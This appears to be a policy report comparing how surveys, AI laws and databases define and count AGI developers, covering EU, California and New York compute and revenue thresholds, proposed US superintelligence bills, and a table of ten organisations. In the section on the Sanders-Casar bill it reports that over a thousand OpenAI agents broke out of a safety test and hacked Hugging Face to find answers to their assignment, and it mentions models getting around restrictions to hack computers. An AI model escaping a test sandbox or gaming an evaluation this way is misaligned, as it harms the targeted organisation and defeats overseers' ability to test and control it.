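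The search's low precision did little harm because someone read the 97 abstracts and removed the irrelevant ones. With so few to read, a much broader search would have been practical. When researchers count papers without reading them, every irrelevant match is included in the total.

Low recall is harder to notice because the missing papers don't appear in the results. CSET warns that initial search terms typically miss relevant work. It recommends a second search based on details of the papers already found, such as their authors, laboratories and funding codes, and says this can double the number of documents. The second search can find papers that use unexpected words, but it favours people connected to those already on the list. Both searches could still miss a researcher who works alone, uses unusual vocabulary and has no well-known colleagues.

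## Laws and databases that count by computing power, revenue or capability

To regulate the most powerful AI models, lawmakers have to specify which models they mean, but they don't have to define AGI. Most lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The thresholds range from 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10²⁶ FLOP. Some lawmakers also use a company's revenue.

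### Two thresholds in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is about as vague as most definitions of AGI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test: a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written description. The Commission had considered it unfeasible to list every task that such a model must be able to do.

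The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the test because it produces text, but it is too narrow to be a general-purpose model. A model below the threshold would still count if it were broadly capable.

The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on a large amount of data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the draft figure was ten times lower. The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and research nonprofits, which it did not think the Act should cover. The threshold therefore partly reflects who the Commission wanted to regulate, and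 does not mark the point at which AI becomes general.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The underlying legal standard is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". A provider can argue that a model above the computing threshold doesn't meet this standard, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before they finish training it.

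Neither threshold depends on revenue or on what the company is trying to build. The Act also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so a laboratory could work towards AGI for years without supplying a model the Act covers.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a broadly useful model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure.

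A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller ones still have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses the same two figures, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 instead counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A new company with no revenue that spent $1 billion on training would have been a large developer under the original rule, but under the amended rule it isn't one until it or an affiliate earns enough revenue.

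A revenue threshold serves the reasonable aim of sparing small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to who might build AGI. A company can have high revenue from advertising, while one that is still doing research may have none.

### Estimating a model's training computation

For an ordinary language model, the European Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

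Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table compares this with each threshold.

| Rule | What it classifies | Computing power | Revenue | Does this model meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | Model | Over 10²³, plus the right type of output | None | Yes |
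| EU, presumed systemic risk | Model | Over 10²⁵ | None | Yes |
| SB 53, frontier developer | Company | Over 10²⁶ | None | No |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Company | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act, large frontier developer | Company | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | No |

Meta earns far more than $500 million a year, but this model alone would not make it a frontier developer in either state. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters.

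The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, and even a figure 30% lower would leave Llama well above the EU's higher threshold. But the formula is easy to misuse. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

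Developers can also calculate the computing power used from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take about 34 minutes to reach 10²³ FLOP, a little over two days to reach 10²⁵, and 23 days to reach 10²⁶. A company with that many chips can easily predict which thresholds it will cross.

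### What the thresholds catch and miss

Two lawyers with the same records of a model's training should usually agree on whether it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they might argue for years about whether the model is AGI. The computing threshold therefore has a big advantage in a law with penalties, because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

A computing-power threshold is much less useful to someone compiling a list from outside the companies. Many companies no longer publish how many parameters their models have or how much data they trained on, so an outsider has to guess the computing power from the likely hardware and the length of training. A survey using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore rely on imprecise estimates.

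The thresholds also miss nearly all the small projects on the older lists of AGI efforts. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ FLOP at half the chip's peak speed costs about $112 million. A university group or a five-person start-up cannot afford that. If one of them found a cheap route to AGI, it would stay outside the frontier laws however well its system worked. The EU could designate a small model that was capable enough, but officials would first have to know about it.

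Efficient models cause a more common problem. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models of its time, some of which had probably taken several times as much computation. Training computation isn't a reliable guide to a model's size either. Among the guidelines' examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below that level because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion.

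The guidelines leave out some computation that affects a model's abilities. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, the computation that went into the large model doesn't count. The guidelines do count computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer later discards. Computation after release doesn't count as training, although many recent models do better when they reason longer about a question.

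The laws also cover companies that train large models but have no interest in AGI. That is fine for a safety law, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intended. Including these companies in a list of AGI efforts would be an error.

### Epoch AI's five alternative tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a database of notable models. It avoids relying on one measure by accepting any model that meets at least one of five criteria:

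- It improved on the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark.
- Other researchers have cited it more than 1,000 times.
- It has indisputable historical significance.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It cost more than $1 million to train, in 2023 dollars.

A candidate must also include some learning, and its developers must have trained it rather than just described it. Epoch also requires reliable documentation that the candidate exists.

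With alternative tests, a model that fails on one measure can qualify on another. A cheap model with an important new method may get in through its benchmark results or, some years later, its citations. An expensive commercial model can get in without a scientific paper. But the entries have less in common as a result, and someone who finds a model in the database can't tell from that alone whether it is powerful, popular or included for its historical importance. Someone also has to judge what has "indisputable historical significance", much as someone has to judge what is "clearly oriented to AGI" for Pei Wang's list.

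Generality isn't one of the five tests, so the database includes narrow systems such as AlphaGo. Because it counts models, one laboratory can have dozens of entries. The database is a good source for questions such as how fast training costs are rising, but counting the developers in it doesn't show how many are trying to build AGI.

### A legal definition of superintelligence

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill defines what it bans by capability. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system is a superintelligence if it does either of two things:

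- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first test is close to what many people call AGI and resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that it refers to cognitive tasks instead of paid work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" generally means something beyond AGI. Under this test, however, a company that achieved AGI by its own definition could have built an illegal superintelligence. The test also doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, which such definitions usually leave unclear.

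An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader still. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is easier than beating them, and a broad range of domains can be far fewer than most domains. Anyone who thinks today's language models are already AGI would probably have to conclude that this version banned them.

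The second test doesn't require generality. A system that excelled at designing viruses and planning their release but was poor at everything else might meet it. Nobody could safely test for this directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

### Precursor traits and today's AI

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. Roll Call reports that they include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Others involve hacking and AI research.

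Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The article argues that the bill would ban these models if that description is accurate.

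Reason adds that the criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It also complains that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly builds better AI), although preventing this is one of Casar's main aims.

The bill's wording doesn't clearly require a system to automate all of AI research, which today's models cannot do. The sponsors could argue that automating "the process" means automating all of it, but their own press release makes that narrow reading harder to defend. Some of the other traits look broad too. If "deceive humans" has its usual meaning, it covers a poker program that bluffs, although nobody thinks such a program is on the way to superintelligence. Reason is right that the definition needs work, at least if the aim is to ban only future systems.

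Sanders and Casar may be content that the bill covers current models, since they cite what those models can do as a reason for it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety test and hacked the company to look for answers to their assignment. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI.

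Precursor traits are also useful because a ban that applied only once someone had built a superintelligence might come too late to enforce. These traits appear earlier, so regulators can act sooner. Similarly, a ban on nuclear weapons works better if it covers enriched uranium.

Some people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Several employees of leading AI companies, however, endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

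The bill uses computing power as well as capability. It would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and Stan reports a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for this pause. The pause would begin at once, before any department existed to judge what a system could do, but companies can apply a numerical threshold themselves. The threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ used in California and New York, and Llama 3.1 405B would exceed it.

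### Other federal definitions

In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill describes superintelligence as systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

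Apart from the parts about autonomy and self-modification, this definition is almost the same as Google DeepMind's 2025 description of AGI, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it uses "superintelligence" for roughly what companies call AGI, perhaps because legislators prefer the more alarming word.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a federal advisory body that reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It described AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are very different standards, and most writers call the second superintelligence. The same AI system could count as superintelligent under a federal bill but fall short of AGI under the commission's report.

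Neither bill has become law. Casar wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the Congress that begins in January 2027, and thinks it might attract Republican votes. Such a ban would not need to define human-level performance, but someone would still have to decide how much help from AI makes AI development "recursive".

### Keeping the numbers current

A fixed computing-power threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so some capable models fall below it. Raising the threshold can fix the first problem but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the opposite.

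The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't require a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

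From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies could tell before training that a definition applied to them, which favours another numerical threshold over a test of capability. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

Another solution is to compare models with one another. Epoch AI, for example, classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training computation when it came out. The EU's phrase "the most advanced models" works in a similar way. A relative rule keeps up with the technology, but a company may not know whether it is covered until it sees what its rivals release. Such a rule also always covers someone, even if the best models at the time are harmless.

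## The same organisations under different rules in 2026

California's frontier law covers a company whether or not it wants to build AGI. Other people have listed companies that want to, or seem to.

### Lists of companies by stated aim

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop advanced AI: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. One indicator in the index is whether "companies developing AGI" have published credible strategies for avoiding catastrophe. A reader might therefore assume that the institute chose companies because they say they are developing AGI.

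The institute mainly looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing in new ones. It judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why it included Mistral, a French company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". This is the only sign that a company's aims affected the selection.

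Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has published a list that does select companies by their stated aim. It names eight that "have explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI", either in public or in response to the institute's 2024 survey. The list is undated, but it mentions models released in early 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The eight are all the companies in the 2026 index except Mistral (Zhipu AI has since renamed itself Z.ai). The two lists aren't independent, since Aguirre helps to run the institute and used its survey, so the match is only weak evidence that selecting by capability and by stated aim gives the same companies. The eight also exclude organisations that want AGI but have no leading model, such as OpenCog.

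The evidence on the list varies in quality. Elon Musk said explicitly that the overarching goal of xAI was "to build a good AGI". Alibaba's chief executive said only that better models and more computing power would bring the company closer to achieving AGI. Aguirre cites a newspaper report that Zhipu was developing video-generation technology as a pathway to AGI.

On the evidence given in its entry, Anthropic fails the list's rule, because the entry contains no statement of intent. Aguirre says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, talks about "powerful AI" instead, and "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". Anthropic may have stated its intent in a survey response, but the entry doesn't cite one.

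### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he dislikes the term AGI. In a footnote, quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*, he calls the term imprecise and says it has gathered hype and "sci-fi baggage". He also complains about AI company leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the world after AGI single-handedly.

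Amodei instead describes "powerful AI", which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can do, and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei (2026) repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and says such AI could be as little as one or two years away. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of the median person, so by their definition powerful AI would be AGI and probably something well beyond it.

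So the doubt about Anthropic is whether it has said that it intends to build powerful AI, not whether powerful AI would be AGI. Both essays predict powerful AI and discuss the consequences, but people can predict something without planning to make it. Anthropic (2026) also describes itself in terms that a company with no interest in AGI could use. On the page that announced its plan to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it calls its work "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" and says it is dedicated to securing the benefits of AI and mitigating the risks.

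Mowshowitz (2026) found a more ambitious plan in the prospectus that Anthropic filed with US regulators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary published the same day, he writes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the mild wording elsewhere is poor evidence that Anthropic has modest aims. A company that wants its AI to build better AI is presumably aiming for something at least as capable as AGI.

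Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) express no such doubt in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which reports their poll of experts for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have "the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence", and they define "AGI labs" as organisations with that goal. They then extend the label to Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research, such as training very large models. An organisation can therefore count as an AGI lab because of either its stated goal or its research.

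One of Schuett and colleagues' results depends on which companies count as AGI labs. The 51 respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from AGI labs averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The questionnaire listed all five companies as examples of AGI labs, so the 1.54 includes anyone from Microsoft or Meta who answered. Under a rule based only on stated aims, those people would have belonged with "other tech company". Outsiders can't check how much difference this would make, because they did not release data on where each respondent worked.

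Including Meta under a rule based on similar research looks better in hindsight, because the company later stated the aim. By the time Aguirre compiled his list, Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta's long-term vision was "to build general intelligence".

### What ten organisations say they are building

The comparison below covers ten organisations: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, OpenCog and MIRI. The group is deliberately mixed rather than representative, so the totals can be used to compare the rules but not to estimate how many AGI efforts exist.

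OpenAI has become more explicit about aiming to build AGI itself. Its original mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which it could in principle achieve by helping somebody else build it. Aguirre reports that more recent documents describe the mission as to "build" AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract in April 2026, which changed their obligations to each other but left OpenAI's mission unchanged.

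Google DeepMind has aimed to build AGI since before OpenAI was founded. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the agreement for Google to buy the company included advancing research into general AI. Its researchers still use the term, and in 2026 they published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI and a report on what might come after it.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the goal is to "explore the essence of AGI", which could describe pure research. But the company has also written on GitHub that it hopes its work will contribute to "our shared AGI goals".

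OpenCog has the clearest aim of the ten. Wang quotes its website, which gives the long-term goal as speeding up the development of beneficial AGI. Its developers hypothesise that their design, if finished and run on a large enough network, will reach human-level general intelligence and eventually go beyond it.

Amazon is harder to place. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no AGI project there, only a donation of computing resources to OpenAI. Amazon has since used "AGI" as the name of the organisation that develops its Nova language models, but the name alone does not establish that the company intends to build AGI. Epoch AI's dataset of AI companies concentrates on those for which training their own models is a core priority, and it classes Amazon as a cloud computing company rather than mainly a model developer.

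The 2020 survey left out MIRI because it worked on safety rather than building AGI. MIRI's leaders now campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The other two organisations avoid the term AGI in their names. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Its founders announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs. LeCun has long objected to the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised rather than general. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", the term he prefers.

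### From AGI to superintelligence

Several companies have moved from the term "AGI" to "superintelligence". Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, after Zuckerberg had talked about building general intelligence. Microsoft formed its MAI Superintelligence Team later that year. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, described AGI as the point at which AI "can match human performance at all tasks", and Fletcher and Khan interpret Microsoft's position as treating AGI as a step towards something else.

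Outsiders have also changed their vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute describes DeepSeek's work as "superintelligence-level research", though DeepSeek's own statements refer to AGI. The institute also checks whether each company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable.

A survey that looks for the term AGI could miss a company that changed its slogan to "superintelligence" while its researchers carried on as before. The obvious solution is to treat the two terms as equivalent. Anyone who builds a system that greatly exceeds human intelligence across the board will have passed AGI on the way, so an aim to build superintelligence normally includes an aim to build AGI.

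The main problem with this solution is that a "superintelligence" need not be general. A company could use the word for a system that diagnoses diseases far better than any doctor and does little else. Companies also have reason to choose an impressive word, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected some tiny firms of doing so. A survey that accepts the word should therefore still check that the company is aiming for broad abilities.

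### Ten organisations under four rules

The table below applies four rules to the ten organisations:

- **2020 survey.** The organisation must have shown some activity in 2024–2026. It must also identify as an AGI project or do research to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. If it works only on deep learning, it must say explicitly that it is trying to build AGI.
- **Three tests.** Wang requires a project to be clearly oriented to AGI, very active and well documented in technical publications. Since he lets ChatGPT represent all large language models, any developer of one passes.
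- **Statement.** The organisation or its leader must have said publicly that it intends to build AGI. A close variant such as "general intelligence" is enough.
- **California.** The organisation must have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and it and its affiliates must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The verdicts are this report's own, and the people who wrote the rules might disagree with some of them. "Unclear" means that the evidence above is missing or conflicting. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. The quotations for OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek date from early 2025 or before, so the verdicts for these three depend on the assumption that they have not abandoned the aim.

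| Organisation | 2020 survey | Three tests | Statement | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Amazon | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
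| AMI Labs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenCog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRI | No | No | No | No |
| **Total yes** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **3** |
| **Total unclear** | **4** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Between three and seven organisations definitely qualify, depending on the rule. If every unclear entry turned out to be a yes, the totals would be nine, nine, eight and eight. Some of those entries are probably no, but missing evidence could still affect the totals as much as the choice of rule does.

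The same five organisations qualify under the 2020 survey's rule and the statement rule, mostly because the survey's rule also requires an explicit statement from deep-learning companies. Of the five, only OpenCog could have qualified under the survey's rule without mentioning AGI.

### Where the rules disagree

**Anthropic** is the hardest organisation to classify. It fails the statement rule because Aguirre looked for a statement of intent and did not find one. It passes the three tests because its Claude models are language models and Wang does not ask what each developer wants. The 2020 survey's rule could include or exclude it. Read strictly, the rule would exclude a deep-learning company that doesn't say it is trying to build AGI. But Fitzgerald and colleagues also wrote that they did not exclude any project explicitly trying to build human-level AI or superintelligence, and powerful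 AI would be at least human-level. They would probably have included a company that predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has the resources to help build one.

Anthropic almost certainly meets the California threshold. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) takes its figure from the prospectus, and Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The law's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, but a company that earns this much in three months very probably earned more than $500 million in 2025. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion, about 7,000 times the $112 million or so that 10²⁶ operations would cost on rented chips.

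The other two yes entries in the California column, for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rest on a similar inference. Both companies compete with Anthropic to have the best models, so they are unlikely to use much less computation. Google DeepMind meets the revenue condition because the law counts affiliates' revenue, and Google's advertising income is enough.

**Meta** passes every rule about aims and probably meets the California rule too. Its revenue is far above that rule's threshold, but it is uncertain whether any of its models used enough computing power. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, and a later model would need about 2.6 times as many to cross the threshold. The unit being counted has also changed. In 2020 only CommAI, a single project at Facebook, made the list, but Zuckerberg's statement now covers the whole company.

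**DeepSeek** also has a stated interest in AGI, but it probably does not meet the California threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the requirement. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026. A single much larger training run would meet the computing condition, but the company would still have to meet the revenue condition.

**Amazon** passes the three tests only because Wang treats language models as a single approach. If he assessed Amazon separately, he might reject it as not clearly oriented to AGI, as he rejected IBM's Watson. The 2020 survey's rule is unclear because the survey left out Google Brain but accepted Baidu on similar evidence. Amazon easily meets the California rule's revenue threshold, but it is uncertain whether it has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

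**OpenCog** meets the three rules about aims. It fails the California rule because, as an open-source research project, it has neither the computing power nor the revenue required. Wang still listed it as very active in February 2026, and it should easily meet the 2020 survey's looser test of activity.

The status of **Safe Superintelligence** and **AMI Labs** is unclear under every rule, for different reasons. Safe Superintelligence has a clear aim but has revealed very little about its research. Fitzgerald and colleagues rejected 39 candidates for showing little sign of AGI research, but it would be odd to reject a company led by one of the best-known researchers in the field for that reason. The three tests are more likely to exclude it, because they require ample technical publications, unless it turns out to be training a language model and can share ChatGPT's entry.

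AMI Labs has the opposite problem. LeCun has published a great deal about his ideas, but he rejects the vocabulary that the rules rely on. He also argues that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, so AMI Labs probably can't share ChatGPT's entry. It could qualify under the 2020 survey's rule if its research counts as an attempt at human-level AI. But because LeCun's approach relies on deep learning, that rule would also require an explicit statement about AGI.

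Neither start-up is likely to meet the California threshold. Both are young research companies, and neither publishes the revenue and computing figures needed to check this.

### Two recounts

The first recount treats "superintelligence" as equivalent to AGI. The only entry that changes is Safe Superintelligence, which moves from unclear to yes under the statement rule and raises that total from five to six. The other results stay the same because the 2020 survey already accepted superintelligence, Wang's tests depend on technical publications, and the California rule does not depend on aims.

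The effect is small partly because Meta had declared an interest in general intelligence before it changed its vocabulary. The effect would be larger in a survey limited to recent statements, because a search for "superintelligence" might then find Meta when a search for "AGI" did not.

Adding one synonym to a survey's list of terms would still miss Anthropic, which uses "powerful AI", and AMI Labs, which uses "advanced machine intelligence". The survey could add those terms too, but companies can invent new ones faster than researchers can collect them. A better rule would be to count a company if the system it describes would qualify as AGI, whatever the company calls it. Someone would then have to judge each description, but a company could not avoid being counted by changing its terminology.

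The second recount treats all language models as one approach, as Wang does. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Amazon then share a single entry, which counts as a yes if at least one of them qualifies. (This is a little unfair to Google DeepMind, which also works on robots and on game-playing systems.)

| Rule | Original total | "Superintelligence" accepted | Language models as one | Both changes |
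| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 survey | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Three tests | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| California | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With both changes applied, the total for the statement rule depends on whether Safe Superintelligence is building a language model. If so, the company joins the shared entry and the total is two.

Counting the language-model companies as one entry changes the totals far more than accepting a new word does. It also removes most of the difference between the rules, since the first three now give the same two entries, language models and OpenCog. Grouping the companies this way suits a count of ideas but hides the competition among the six of them.

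Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as building AGI under every rule, with Google Brain and DeepMind sharing an entry after their merger. Meta and DeepSeek might also do so if their training runs and revenue are large enough for the California rule. Anthropic would too if the rules didn't depend on its choice of words. MIRI doesn't count under any of the rules.
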